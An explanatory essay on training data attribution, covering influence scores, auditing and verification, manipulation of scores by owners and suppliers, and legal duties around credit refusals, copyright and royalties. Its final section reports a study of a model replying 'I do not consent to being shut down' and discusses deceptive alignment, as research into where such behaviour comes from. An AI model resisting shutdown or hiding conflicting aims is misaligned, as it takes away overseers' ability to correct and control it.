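A bank could describe the dataset as a whole instead of listing examples. In *Does Transparency About Training Data Change How Users Trust AI?*, Anik describes an early project on this idea that Anik and Bunt published in 2021. It involved 44 participants across two studies. In the second, 27 people read about imaginary systems with high or low stakes and training data that was either balanced or had obvious warning signs. The interviews suggested that descriptions of training data could affect how people judged a system's trustworthiness and help them assess its fairness.

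Comparing good data with bad is a better design than only asking whether an explanation increases trust, because it can show whether people become more sceptical when they have reason to be. But the evidence comes from a small number of people judging hypothetical systems, and it doesn't show that they would make better decisions with a real one.

A description of the training data might show the translator that only 200 of the bank's 50,000 borrowers were self-employed, which no list of ten loans could show. She could then ask whether the bank had enough data to judge people like her. But the description wouldn't show whether those 200 loans affected her own score.

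### What a person can do with the list

Developers can do the most with an influence list because they can act on it and see the result. If one of the four defaults looks miscoded, the developer can check the original file, correct the record and retrain the model. Even a list that is often wrong may save time if its suggestions are quick to check. Tools for this already exist, such as LLM Attributor, a software library by Lee, Wang and colleagues that displays the training data to which it attributes a language model's output.

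The loan officer can't retrain the model, but can compare the four borrowers with the translator and look for differences the model may have missed. Perhaps all four had been in business for less than a year, while the translator has a ten-year record under a previous business name. The officer should use the loans to question the prediction, not as further evidence for it. The bank could also ask officers to record a provisional decision before they see the AI's advice, to measure how often the advice and the list changed a correct decision into a wrong one.

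The translator can point out the same differences, or say that a record is wrong if she knows something about it. However, she can't tell whether the bank chose the right four loans, and a list that makes the refusal seem reasonable could discourage her from challenging a mistake. We can't learn much about her from Cau and Spano's participants, because they played the lender and had no stake in whether an applicant got the money.

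None of the reliance experiments above ranked its examples by influence. Barshan and colleagues mention an earlier study that showed people highly influential training examples alongside a model's predictions, but that study measured the effect on people's trust. A direct test would give loan officers the same predictions with the most influential loans, the most similar loans, random loans or no loans, and compare their decisions when the model was right and when it was wrong. Testing whether the list helps applicants would require a separate experiment, in which people who had been refused loans tried to work out whether the refusal was a mistake.

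## Whether outsiders can obtain and check the scores

Calculating influence scores requires the model's parameters, the training data and enough computing power to process both. Some methods also require copies of the model saved during training, the optimiser's records or the training program. The bank has all of these. The translator has none of them, and an auditor can get only what the bank agrees or is required to hand over.

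*Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* showed in September 2025 that access varies widely between systems. Anyone can download the parameters, settings and training code of Stable Audio Open, a sound generator. Users of Suno, a commercial music generator, can only send it requests and listen to the results. Outsiders usually can't even send requests to a system that a company runs internally, such as a financial risk model or the bank's credit model.

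### Substitute models

An outsider who has the training data but not the model can train a substitute on the same data and use it to calculate the scores. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) reports that training data influences small and large models in consistent ways, which is a reason to expect a substitute to work.

The September 2025 study tested the idea on a ResNet-9 image classifier that the researchers had trained on 5,000 photographs to tell cats from dogs. They trained various substitutes on the same photographs and scored the photographs with TRAK. The table gives each substitute's linear datamodeling score (LDS), based on retraining the original classifier on 50 random subsets.

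| Substitute | Size relative to the original | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| Same design | 100% | 0.32 |
| Wider version | 157% | 0.32 |
| Deeper version | 228% | 0.28 |
| Smaller version | 25% | 0.28 |
| Very small version | 1.5% | 0.21 |
| Plain convolutional network | 5.5% | 0.14 |
| ResNet-18 | 231% | 0.10 |
| Logistic regression | 0.1% | 0.05 |

The substitute model's design mattered much more than its size. The researchers conclude that attribution remains feasible if the outsider knows the original model's general architecture. But ResNet-18, which belongs to the same family as the original, did worse than a plain convolutional network, so knowing the family may not be enough.

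If outsiders can send requests to the original model, they can also train the substitute to imitate its answers. This made the two models' outputs more alike but barely improved the scores, since two models can give the same answers and still have quite different gradients. With the same design, the LDS rose only from 0.324 to 0.332.

Scores from a substitute model also have the method's weaknesses. Even with the right design, the LDS was only 0.32 for the image classifier and 0.17 for GPT-2. The GPT-2 result rose slightly, to 0.18, when the researchers used a copy they had not yet fine-tuned on the data in question. That could save an outsider a lot of computation, but it also suggests that the scores depend little on what the finished model learned. The researchers point out that the LDS tests a way of training models, not one particular model. An auditor with a good substitute might therefore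 learn which loans tend to matter to models like the bank's, but not why this model refused the translator. Every experiment also gave the outsider the complete training data, which a bank would be especially reluctant to release.

### Fully open models

Outsiders can do much more when a developer publishes everything, as the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) does with its Olmo language models. Ai2 promised "full traceability back to training data" when it announced the latest main series, *Olmo 3*, in November 2025.

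Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* describes how Matlin and Chakraborty used Olmo 3 to investigate where a model's social reasoning comes from. The training data contains about 1.26 billion documents in 576 categories. They sampled 5.68 million, less than half a percent, estimated each document's influence on the model's answers to four sets of test questions, and added up the scores by category. The answers about social situations depended unusually heavily on literature, discussions of social life and customer-support conversations.

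In one experiment, researchers made the model unlearn the most influential documents in the literature category. Its score on the social questions fell further than when it unlearned random documents from the same category. This suggests that the most influential literature mattered as a group, but doesn't show that any one story did.

The interpretability company Goodfire used the same series to investigate why a model had become more willing to comply with harmful requests after one stage of training. According to Ai2, Goodfire traced part of the change to individual training examples and tested ways to correct it. The company could do this because Ai2 publishes the examples, the training recipes and copies of the model from before and after that stage.

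Retraining is still expensive for most outsiders, so smaller open models are useful too. On November 30, 2026, Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* announced five models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, together with their training code and copies saved during training.

These accounts come from Ai2, which has an interest in showing that openness is useful, but independent teams did the work and the materials are public. The larger limitation is that people mostly want explanations from closed models. Findings about Olmo 3 are evidence about a closed chat model only to the extent that the two models learned in similar ways, and outsiders can't check that.

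### Searching for matching text

Olmo users can also look up the training data themselves. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, present a tool that highlights phrases in a model's reply and shows training documents that contain them. It searches 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, and takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical reply. It works as follows:

1. It finds every phrase in the reply that appears word for word in the training data, ignoring phrases that are part of a longer match.
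2. It keeps the most distinctive phrases, about one for every 20 tokens of the reply. To judge this, it multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each phrase, so long phrases with rare words come first.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each phrase, choosing at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping phrases and ranks the documents by how well their words match the whole conversation, using BM25.

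The search is fast because the team sorted every position in the training text alphabetically by the words that follow it, so that all occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in the index.

Like other text searches, OLMoTrace doesn't use the model's parameters, so it doesn't estimate influence. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents it finds as causes of the reply, or as evidence that the reply is true. They chose text matching because they consider influence functions intractable for trillions of tokens. Hanna Hajishirzi, who leads language research at Ai2, told the technology news site GeekWire, "Scientifically, we won't say this is the cause, but intuitively, it makes sense."

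Matching text can be more useful than an influence score when the training data is repetitive. In the example of the ten documents about a bridge, OLMoTrace could show all ten if they gave the bridge's opening year in the same words, but it would miss any that worded it differently.

Small changes in wording also make longer passages harder to trace. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name broke the match into shorter pieces that many documents shared, so the true source no longer ranked first. On passages of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace did much worse than a method that compares many small fragments of code.

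A tool like this wouldn't help the translator, because a credit score contains no phrases to search for.

### Privacy, secrecy and cost

The four defaulted loans are also other people's financial records. If the bank showed them to the translator, she would learn what the borrowers earned and owed, and that they had failed to repay. Removing the names might not protect the borrowers, since she may well know the other self-employed translators in her town. Liu and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk with OLMoTrace, which could make personal information in the training data easier to find.

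The bank could describe the loans in general terms, such as "four self-employed borrowers with short trading histories". But then the translator couldn't tell whether the records were accurate or even existed. An auditor bound by confidentiality could check the records for her, though she would have to trust the auditor.

AI companies have further reasons to keep their data private. In a 2024 study of the prospects for wider use of training data attribution, Cheng and colleagues write that companies could lose a competitive advantage, since choosing good data is a large part of building a good model, and could be sued over how they collected the data. They expected public access to improve accountability and fact-checking and to speed up outside research. But some of the things that benefit the public could also harm the companies. For instance, a tool that lets authors discover their books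 in the training data also helps them sue.

Companies have good reasons to build influence-scoring tools for their own use, because finding harmful or misleading data improves their models. Cheng and colleagues therefore expected that most companies would keep the tools private, that a few might offer them as a feature, and that governments were very unlikely to require public access. Laws that require developers to publish summaries of their training data do little to change this, because nobody can score individual examples from a summary.

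They also suggest that a company could compromise by letting outsiders search only some of its data, or by naming the source of an influential text without showing the text. An author might be satisfied with the name of a book, but an auditor would still depend on the company for everything it left out.

Cheng and colleagues estimated that setting up the most efficient influence methods would take about as much computation as pretraining the model, and far more storage than the model itself. A company that has already trained a large model could afford that, but few auditors could. These are informed judgments about incentives, not measurements. Ai2 is a partial exception, though as a non-profit it has less to lose by publishing its data.

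### Reasons to bend the scores

A developer who uses influence scores to find faults has no reason to falsify them, but that changes when money or blame depends on the results. A bank that refuses a loan would like its refusal to look reasonable. A company that pays its data suppliers according to influence saves money if the scores are low, while each supplier earns more if its own scores are high.

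Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, studied how a model's owner could make a particular training example rank as the most influential. The owner calculates the scores correctly, but on an altered model that is nearly as accurate as the original. On three collections of photographs, this moved a randomly chosen example to the top of the ranking in 64% to 88% of attempts while reducing accuracy by no more than 3 percentage points. The highest success rate, 94%, came with a 5.4-point loss of accuracy. In a separate experiment, manipulated scores changed measures of fairness by up to 16% in models later built using those scores.

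These experiments used simple classifiers, and the rankings for photographs measured influence on a whole set of test cases. The experiments don't show that the bank could choose which four loans appeared at the top of the translator's own list. Yadav and colleagues also prove that some examples' scores can't be manipulated whatever the owner does to the model. Still, the result is a serious problem for auditors. Recalculating every score would reveal no error, so they would also have to check how the bank trained the model.

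Scores that a bank made up would be easier to detect. The scores for each application form a list of 50,000 numbers. If the bank's model is a logistic regression with 20 parameters, every such list must be a weighted sum of the same 20 basic lists. An auditor who submitted a few more than 20 test applications could check whether the bank's answers fitted this pattern, without seeing any of the loans.

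Data suppliers can also influence the scores. *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) considers a scheme that pays only for the most influential training examples. In tests on image classifiers and text generators, a dishonest supplier slightly changed its own data and raised its share of the payments to between 185% and 643% of the original level. It did this without seeing the model's parameters, the other suppliers' data or the scores.

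Similar problems arise when several organisations train a model together without pooling their data. Hospitals, for example, can each train a shared model on their own patients' records and send a central server only the resulting changes to the model. Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, simulated this with ten participants and measured their contributions with a form of Shapley value. In each of nine settings, the participant with the lowest contribution tried to inflate its score. It rose from tenth place to second in one setting, and to between fourth and seventh in the others. A standard defence, which discards unusual changes, caught this participant in at most 2% of training rounds, while picking a participant at random would have caught it in 10%.

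The shared model's accuracy never fell by more than 4.4 percentage points and rose in three of the nine settings, once by 7 points. Some of the extra credit may therefore have been deserved, which makes it harder to tell manipulation from honest improvement.

Schoenegger and Roth found that different families of methods agree very little, so a bank might be able to get a list it likes by choosing among methods, without manipulating any scores. A regulator could make this harder by requiring the bank to commit to a method and its settings, including the damping constant, before it makes any decisions.

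### Checking scores without recalculating them

An auditor who distrusts the bank's scores could recalculate them, but might need as much computing power as the bank. Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel (2025), in *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution*, designed a check that needs less. In their terms, the bank is the prover, which has plenty of computing power, and the auditor is the verifier, which has little. Both have the training data and the training program.

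The check treats the scores as predictions of what happens when the model trains on only part of the data. Let x record a random subset, with +1 for every example in it and −1 for every example left out. Let f(x) be the model's output after training on that subset, and let a be the list of scores. The predicted output is a·x, which adds the scores of the included examples and subtracts the others. The error of the scores is then

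error(a) = average of (f(x) − a·x)² over random subsets

The auditor can estimate this error by training models on random subsets and comparing their outputs with the predicted outputs. The number of models needed depends on the precision the auditor wants, not on the number of loans, just as the size of an opinion poll doesn't depend on the size of the country.

A small error doesn't show that the bank reported the scores honestly. Suppose the translator's output, on a scale from −1 to 1, has a variance of 0.05 across subsets, and the best possible scores leave 0.01 of this unexplained. If the bank halves every score, the predictions miss half of each effect. Because errors are squared, this adds a quarter of the 0.04 that the scores had explained, raising the error to 0.02. An auditor who measures 0.02 can't tell whether the bank halved the scores or the model is just hard to predict. The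 LDS would stay the same, because it compares only rankings. A company that paid its suppliers in proportion to their scores could halve its bill this way.

Karchmer and colleagues therefore test how close the scores are to the best possible ones:

error(a) − error(a*) ≤ ε

Here a* is the list of scores with the smallest possible error, and ε is the gap the auditor will tolerate. Finding a* is the expensive job that the auditor wants to avoid, but a technique that Saunshi and colleagues published in 2022 can estimate its error without finding it. Take two random subsets that partly overlap, train a model on each, and multiply the two outputs. The average product depends on a number ρ, which is 0 if the subsets are unrelated and 1 if they are identical:

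h(ρ) = B₀ + B₁ρ + B₂ρ² + …

B₁ is the variation that separate scores for each example can explain. B₂ and the later terms come from interactions between examples, which individual scores cannot capture. The smallest possible error for such scores is therefore h(1) − B₀ − B₁, and measuring h at a few values of ρ is enough to estimate it.

Estimating it to within ε takes a number of training runs that grows as 1/ε³. Karchmer and colleagues transfer most of this work to the bank:

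1. The auditor chooses about 1/ε³ random subsets, with a random seed for each, and sends them to the bank. The auditor secretly marks about 1/ε² of them for checking.
2. The bank trains a model on every subset and returns the models along with its scores.
3. The auditor retrains the marked models. If any of them differs from the bank's version, the auditor rejects the scores.
4. The auditor uses the bank's models to estimate the smallest possible error, and trains about 1/ε² more models to measure the error of the bank's scores.
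5. If the two errors are close enough, the auditor accepts the scores.

If the bank falsifies many models, the auditor will probably catch one, and falsifying only a few hardly changes the estimate. Karchmer and colleagues prove that bad scores fail the test with high probability, even if the bank has unlimited computing power.

With ε = 0.1, the auditor has to train 1/ε² = 100 models and the bank 1/ε³ = 1,000, up to a constant factor, whether the dataset holds 50,000 loans or a billion documents. The constant matters. If 10 of the 1,000 models were false, an auditor who checked 100 would miss all 10 about 35% of the time, so a reliable test would need more checks.

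A tolerance of 0.1 can also be far too loose. In the example above, the halved scores would pass because they are only 0.01 worse than the best ones. Even a list of zeros would pass, because it is 0.04 worse. To catch the halving, ε would have to be below 0.01, so the auditor would need more than 10,000 training runs and the bank more than a million, again up to a constant.

If the bank's model takes a second to train, the auditor could finish 10,000 runs in under three hours. The auditor could use the same models to check the scores for many refused applicants, since the number of runs grows only with the logarithm of the number of queries. For a frontier language model, even 100 runs would be unaffordable at millions of dollars each, and the developer would have to do ten times as many. Each run costs more as the dataset grows, although the number of runs stays the same. Large training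 runs also rarely repeat exactly, so the auditor would need a looser test of whether two models match.

The test also does little to protect the few scores that the translator would see. Suppose including any one of the four defaults in the training data lowers her output by 0.02. If the random subsets contain each loan half the time, replacing one of these scores with zero adds only 0.0001 to the error, and replacing all four adds 0.0004. The bank could leave the four most important loans off her list and still pass at a tolerance of 0.01. An auditor could easily check the loans on the list by retraining without them, but that wouldn't reveal any the bank had left out.

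The test also doesn't solve the privacy problem, because the auditor needs the loan records. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the data. *ZK-Value* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses such proofs for data marketplaces, where an operator divides each buyer's payment among the people who supplied the data. Earlier systems were too slow or had to disclose the data used for testing. *ZK-Value* is faster partly because it uses a simpler score, which counts how often similar records fall into the same group instead of measuring the distance between every pair. With such a system, an auditor could confirm, without seeing anybody's records, that the operator had followed its formula. But as Karchmer and colleagues point out, proof of a correct calculation doesn't show that the scores are close to the best possible ones.

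## Legal duties, blame and payment

Accurate influence scores would help the translator more if she had a legal right to see them. Influence scores don't appear in any of the laws below, so a company could use them only to meet duties that legislators wrote for other kinds of information.

### Reasons for a refusal

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when an organisation makes a significant decision about them solely by automated means. The leading case on this right is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The agency claimed its method was a trade secret. It told her that it had given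 certain social and demographic data equal weight. An Austrian court found this explanation inadequate, and a second Austrian court then asked the Court of Justice what the agency had to provide.

The Court of Justice ruled that she could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her personal data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement. She must be able to understand which of her data the agency used, so that she can contest the decision. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result.

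The bank could meet this standard without using any training data by telling the translator that the model would have approved her with two more years of trading. A list of four defaulted loans wouldn't meet it, however accurate the scores, because it doesn't show which of her own details affected the decision.

Suppose she then asks why the model treats a short trading history as risky. Influence scores might show that it learned this largely from four loans, one of them miscoded, which would give her a much stronger challenge. The GDPR probably does not entitle her to this information. She could cite the Court's statement that the "logic involved" can cover the use of "personal data and other data", but the final ruling refers only to the person's own data.

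If the loan records counted as part of the explanation, the bank couldn't withhold them just because they contain other people's data. It would have to give them to the data protection authority or a court, which would weigh the interests on both sides. The authority's staff have a duty of secrecy and can demand any information they need, so they could check the four records without showing them to the translator. But if they found a miscoded loan, the right to have it corrected would belong to that borrower, who has no reason to know that the error is hurting the translator.

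The GDPR right may not apply if a loan officer makes the real decision. But the Court held in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself count as the decision if the lender relies on it heavily. The EU's AI Act also covers decisions that people make based on an AI system's output. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, an affected person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken". In the translator's case, "main elements" more naturally refers to her income, debts and trading history than to the records of past borrowers.

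It is unclear whether she could use this right yet. An unofficial guide, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, dates it from August 2, 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which delayed parts of the Act, doesn't postpone Article 86. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the regulation postpones until December 2, 2027 the rules for classifying systems like the bank's as high-risk. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness will be classified that way, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). The regulation also exempts high-risk systems in use before the new date unless their design later changes significantly, so the bank's current model might never come under the article.

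In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender that refuses credit to give accurate, specific reasons. The ABA Banking Journal (2022) reported guidance from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) that a lender can't excuse itself from this duty by saying its technology is "too complicated or opaque to understand". The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2023) says that lenders may not rely on the reasons listed on the bureau's sample form if those reasons don't accurately and specifically describe why they refused. A lender could give "You have been self-employed for less than two years" as a reason, but not "Four similar borrowers defaulted", which fails here for the same reason that it fails under the GDPR.

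Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes that took effect on July 21, 2026. None of them concerns these notices, but one removes the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful because of its unequal results even if nobody intended them. If influence scores showed that training on old loans had led a model to score women lower, that finding alone would now carry less weight under Regulation B.

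### Public summaries of training data

Article 53 of the AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. The EU's AI Office provides a template for this summary, in which companies name their main datasets and the web domains they scraped most, and state whether they used customers' data or AI-generated data. As Massa, Grech and Scicluna explain, these duties began on August 2, 2025, and the EU gained stronger powers to enforce them a year later. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties began.

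California's AB 2013, in effect since January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their datasets. The summary must cover where the data came from, whether the developer bought or licensed any of it, and whether it includes copyrighted works or personal information. Neither law helps the translator, because the bank's credit model is neither general-purpose nor generative.

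These summaries describe what went into training but don't show how much each source affected the model's answers. Suppose a patients' forum supplied 0.1% of a chatbot's training text and a news site supplied 5%. The forum could still have far more influence on answers about a rare disease, and the summary would not show this. A developer could publish each source's share of the influence on answers to a fixed set of questions next to its share of the text. Matlin and Chakraborty's work on Olmo 3, which added up influence by category of document, shows that the calculation is possible for at least a sample of the data. These figures could help a regulator decide which sources to inspect first.

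But the forum wouldn't have a single influence figure, because its influence depends on the question. Whoever chose the questions would partly determine the figures, and outsiders couldn't check them without the data. The figures also couldn't replace the existing summary. A novelist who wants to know whether a company copied her book needs to know if it was in the training data, even if it had no influence on any output.

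### Copyright claims

A company may copy a work when it collects training data, and the trained model may then store the work or reproduce it in an output. *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) counts more than 100 pending lawsuits over generative AI, most of which challenge the training.

Influence has little bearing on those claims, because the copying happened before the model produced anything. Developers generally admit the copying and rely on fair use, a US doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. In 2025, courts accepted this defence in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, although the *Kadrey* court emphasised that the authors had offered too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. Another court rejected the defence in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, mainly because Ross was developing a competing product.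 An author might use influence scores to show that a model had learned much from her novels, but market harm depends on whether readers buy the output instead of her books.

Courts disagree about whether a model can itself be a copy. In November 2025, a Munich court found that ChatGPT contained a copy of song lyrics that appeared in its outputs. An English court reached the opposite conclusion about photographs and the image generator Stable Diffusion. US courts had not yet decided the question when Lemley and Cooper wrote. The two predict that US courts will find a copy only where the work is straightforward to extract from the model, though they consider that unsatisfying as policy. Lemley has represented defendants in several of these cases, including *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, but had no clients as of July 2026.

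A lawyer could test for extraction without influence scores, by prompting the model and comparing its output with the work. A high influence score also wouldn't prove extraction. For example, the Hal scene ranked first for the reply about shutdown, but the reply didn't reproduce it.

Influence matters most in copyright claims about a model's outputs, because the law doesn't prohibit creating something similar independently. In MIT's announcement, the Cornell law professor James Grimmelmann says that attribution, if it worked, would show whether a similarity came from copying or coincidence. But he thinks Dai and Gifford's finding of attribution decay is a reason to expect that attribution "will fail for interesting models", so courts will need other methods.

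Courts already usually let a claimant support a claim of copying by showing that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are similar. Training records could prove access. Similarity is weaker evidence than it was, because Dai and Gifford's models often produced the same resemblance when trained without the matching image.

Gifford calls the models "creative" and suggests that the result raises questions about fair use, whether AI outputs can themselves be copyrighted, and how to compensate authors. Gifford also thinks companies should redesign their models to be able to show that outputs don't derive from any individual's work. Dai told Semafor, "We might have to rethink what intellectual property means" (*Gen AI outputs are unattributable, study finds*, 2026).

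If decay holds for commercial generators, it would give a defendant a useful argument in a dispute over one picture and one photograph. The argument wouldn't be conclusive, because duplicates can hide a work's influence, as with the ten documents about the bridge. A court would have to insist on removing every copy of the photograph at once. The result also doesn't directly affect the larger group of lawsuits about training, where the claimants object to the copying regardless of what the model later produces.

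### Royalties in proportion to influence

A music generator could pay rights-holders according to how much each recording influenced its output. If R is the money set aside from one generated song, the payment for recording i is

R × s⁺(i) / Σ s⁺(j)

where s⁺ is the influence score if it is positive and zero otherwise, and the sum covers every recording in the training data. Suppose R is €1 and four recordings have scores of 6, 3, 1 and −2. They earn 60 cents, 30 cents, 10 cents and nothing. The formula leaves the parties to agree on the size of R, on whether to count individual recordings or whole catalogues, and on whether a negative score should reduce what an artist earns from other songs.

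At least one licence for training AI uses calculations of training-data influence. *Sweden’s STIM Built an Ecosystem for Training AI Models on Copyrighted Music* reports that STIM, which collects royalties for more than 100,000 composers and recording artists, created a licence for training AI on their music. The startup Sureel calculates how much training examples influence a model's output, and the music generator Songfox was the first to take the licence. According to Making Scene's *AI Training Royalties Are Coming*, Warner Music Group bought Sureel in June 2026, and Symphonic Distribution announced in July that its artists could opt in to licensed datasets that Sureel tracks. These agreements don't show that any musician has yet been paid in proportion to influence.

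Attribution decay would be a problem for such a scheme. If no output depended on any single recording, every leave-one-out score would be zero and the formula could not divide the money. Shapley values would avoid this, but each of a million interchangeable recordings would get a millionth of the money. If the company set aside 10 cents for each generated song, a recording would earn €1 after ten million songs. The company could pay these equal shares without calculating influence. Calculating it would substantially change payments only for distinctive recordings, on which some outputs do depend.

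The scores would also have to withstand manipulation by suppliers and by the company that pays them. Warner's purchase of Sureel adds a conflict of interest, because a record company with its own catalogue now owns the business that measures influence. Sureel still operates as a separate platform, but other rights-holders would have good reason to want independent checks.

Systems that look up documents while answering can give credit more easily. Hardinges and Bejan (2026) point out in *Attribution in the Age of AI* that these systems can link each claim to a source they retrieved, although one study found that leading search-enabled models gave no attribution in more than 30% of their responses. A publisher could in principle charge for each use of a retrieved article, and both sides could check the record. These payments would cover the documents used in the answer, but not the text used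 to train the model.

### Credit without a single creator

In *Diffusing the Creator*, Khosrowi, Finn and Clark (2023) argue that a generated picture is made by a collective rather than a single creator. The collective can include the user, the developers, the people whose work was in the training data and even the AI system. In their view, credit comes in degrees. It depends on how much difference a contribution made, how easily something else could have replaced it, how directly it shaped the picture, and how much control, originality, effort, leadership and independence the contributor showed.

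They imagine a digital artist, Jamal, who has spent years developing a distinctive style that a generator can now imitate. They assume that the generator couldn't produce that style without Jamal's work, and that if Jamal had used warmer colours, the imitations would too. Jamal therefore has some claim to be a distant co-creator. Jimmy, who posted 27 ordinary photographs of a cat, has almost no such claim, because the generator's cats would look the same without them.

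Influence scores could test the factual part of this argument. Retraining without Jamal's files might show that the generator still imitates his style, perhaps because other people had copied it. But the scores measure only the difference a contribution made, so they can't show how much weight to give effort or originality. Khosrowi and colleagues leave questions about payment and copyright open.

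Jamal can deserve credit without having known that the generator existed, but people normally deserve blame only if they did something wrong or neglected a duty. The four defaulters helped cause the translator to be refused, but they did her no wrong. If one of the loans was miscoded, the fault might lie with the clerk who entered it, the manager who never had the records checked, the team that selected the data, or the executives who let the model make decisions. The loan's influence score would be the same in every case, so an investigator would need records of who did what and what they knew.

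### Tracing a fault to a stage of development

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, attribute a model's behaviour to stages of its development, such as pretraining and fine-tuning, instead of to individual examples. They ask how the finished model would have behaved if the training steps in one stage had not happened. The effect of stage S on an output x is

γ(x, θ̂) − γ(x, θ̂ without S)

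where γ measures the behaviour, for example as the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct answer.

They estimate this without retraining. For each step in the stage, they take the change it made to the parameters and to the optimiser's momentum, a running record of past gradients. They calculate how the later steps would have carried that change through to the final parameters, then multiply the result by the gradient of γ. They add up these products to get the stage's score. The part of the calculation that takes the most computing doesn't depend on the output, so an auditor could reuse it for many queries.

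To check the estimates, they retrained models with one stage skipped and compared the results. On handwritten digits, the average correlation was 0.95. The table gives the correlations for three other tasks, each with three stages that used different data.

| Task | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising blond hair in celebrity photographs | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Detecting toxic comments | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
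| Classifying chest X-rays | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

They also looked for the stages of training in which a model learned a misleading shortcut. Hair colour and gender are correlated in the celebrity photographs, so a model can learn to judge hair colour by gender. They divided the model's training into ten stages and retrained it without the two that had most strengthened this association. The model then relied less on gender. When they instead left out the stage that had most weakened the association, it relied more on gender. They found a similar pattern for toxic comments, where the shortcut was words for race, gender and religion.

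Zhang and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the estimation error, which grows exponentially with the amount of training after the stage begins. The estimates are therefore hardest to trust for the earliest stage, pretraining. The method was also worse at finding deliberately corrupted examples when they were spread evenly through training. It requires a full record of the training run and assumes a simpler optimiser than AdamW, which most developers use. It is not yet known whether the method can work on very large models. The researchers describe it as a tool for auditing and diagnosis.

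Measuring the effect of each training stage would be most useful for accountability when different companies ran different stages. Suppose a vendor trained a credit model on national data, a bank fine-tuned it on its own loans, and the model rejected a translator's application. If skipping the bank's stage would have got her approved but skipping the vendor's would not, she would know that the bank's training had made the difference. But if skipping either stage would have got her approved, each is responsible for the whole effect and the shares add up to 200%, so someone would still have to decide how to divide the blame.

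The scores also leave out anything a company failed to do. If the bank never tested its model on self-employed applicants, that may be its worst failing, but it can't get a score because only stages that took place are scored.

### Data suppliers and developers

Influence evidence could spread responsibility to the people who supplied the training data. A developer facing a lawsuit could point to the texts ranked most influential and argue that their publishers should share the cost. Sometimes that would be fair, such as when a supplier knowingly sold mislabelled records or deliberately corrupted them. Influence scores could help to show that this affected the system's output. For consistency, a supplier that accepts royalties in proportion to its influence on good outputs should perhaps also bear some of the cost of bad ones.

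But most people whose work ends up in training data never agreed to supply it. The science-fiction writer who made Hal plead with the crew could not have foreseen or prevented a chat model learning from the scene, whereas the developer could have left it out or trained the model further to respond differently. Influence scores may even strengthen the case against the developer, because it is harder for a company to claim it couldn't have known about the examples behind a harmful output once it can find them. Companies might therefore avoid calculating the scores unless a regulator required them to.

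Khosrowi and colleagues argue that developers can't pass their responsibility to users by describing a generator as a mere tool. They cite reports that large technology companies lobbied during the AI Act negotiations to shift duties onto users and onto businesses that build on their models. The same argument implies that developers can't pass responsibility back to the people who made the training data.

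The laws on giving reasons already put the duty on the organisation that uses the system or processes the person's data. The bank must explain the refusal to the translator whether the fault began with a borrower, a clerk or an outside vendor. It could still use influence scores to recover money from a vendor that sold it bad records, if it could also show that the vendor broke a contract or was careless. I think this is right, because the bank chose the data and the translator has no practical way to pursue everyone who contributed to it.

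## Tracing a model's values and misbehaviour to training data

When a model replies "I do not consent to being shut down," an alignment researcher wants to know what the model has learned but can't tell from the reply alone. The model might have stitched together passages from its training text. It might be playing a role, since that text includes stories about computers that plead with their crews. Or it might have picked up a general tendency to keep itself running, which could affect its actions as well as its words.

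Grosse and colleagues hoped that influence scores could help distinguish between such explanations. If the model had stitched passages together, the top-ranked texts should contain near-copies of the reply. Texts that shared only a theme with the reply would suggest that the model had learned something more abstract. They also mentioned a more worrying possibility, deceptive alignment, in which a model gives the answers people expect from a harmless AI but has aims that conflict with theirs. They thought this very unlikely in the models of 2023, but hard to rule out directly.

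### What the shutdown reply showed

The largest model's top texts, such as the Hal scene, shared a theme with the reply, while the smallest model's shared only a few words or phrases. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), a summary of the study, reports the same trend across four models with between 810 million and 52 billion parameters. The researchers also translated the conversation about shutdown into Korean and Turkish, and measured how much the ten top-ranked English texts influenced the translated reply. The influence was much stronger in larger models, which is hard to explain if they were only matching strings of English words.

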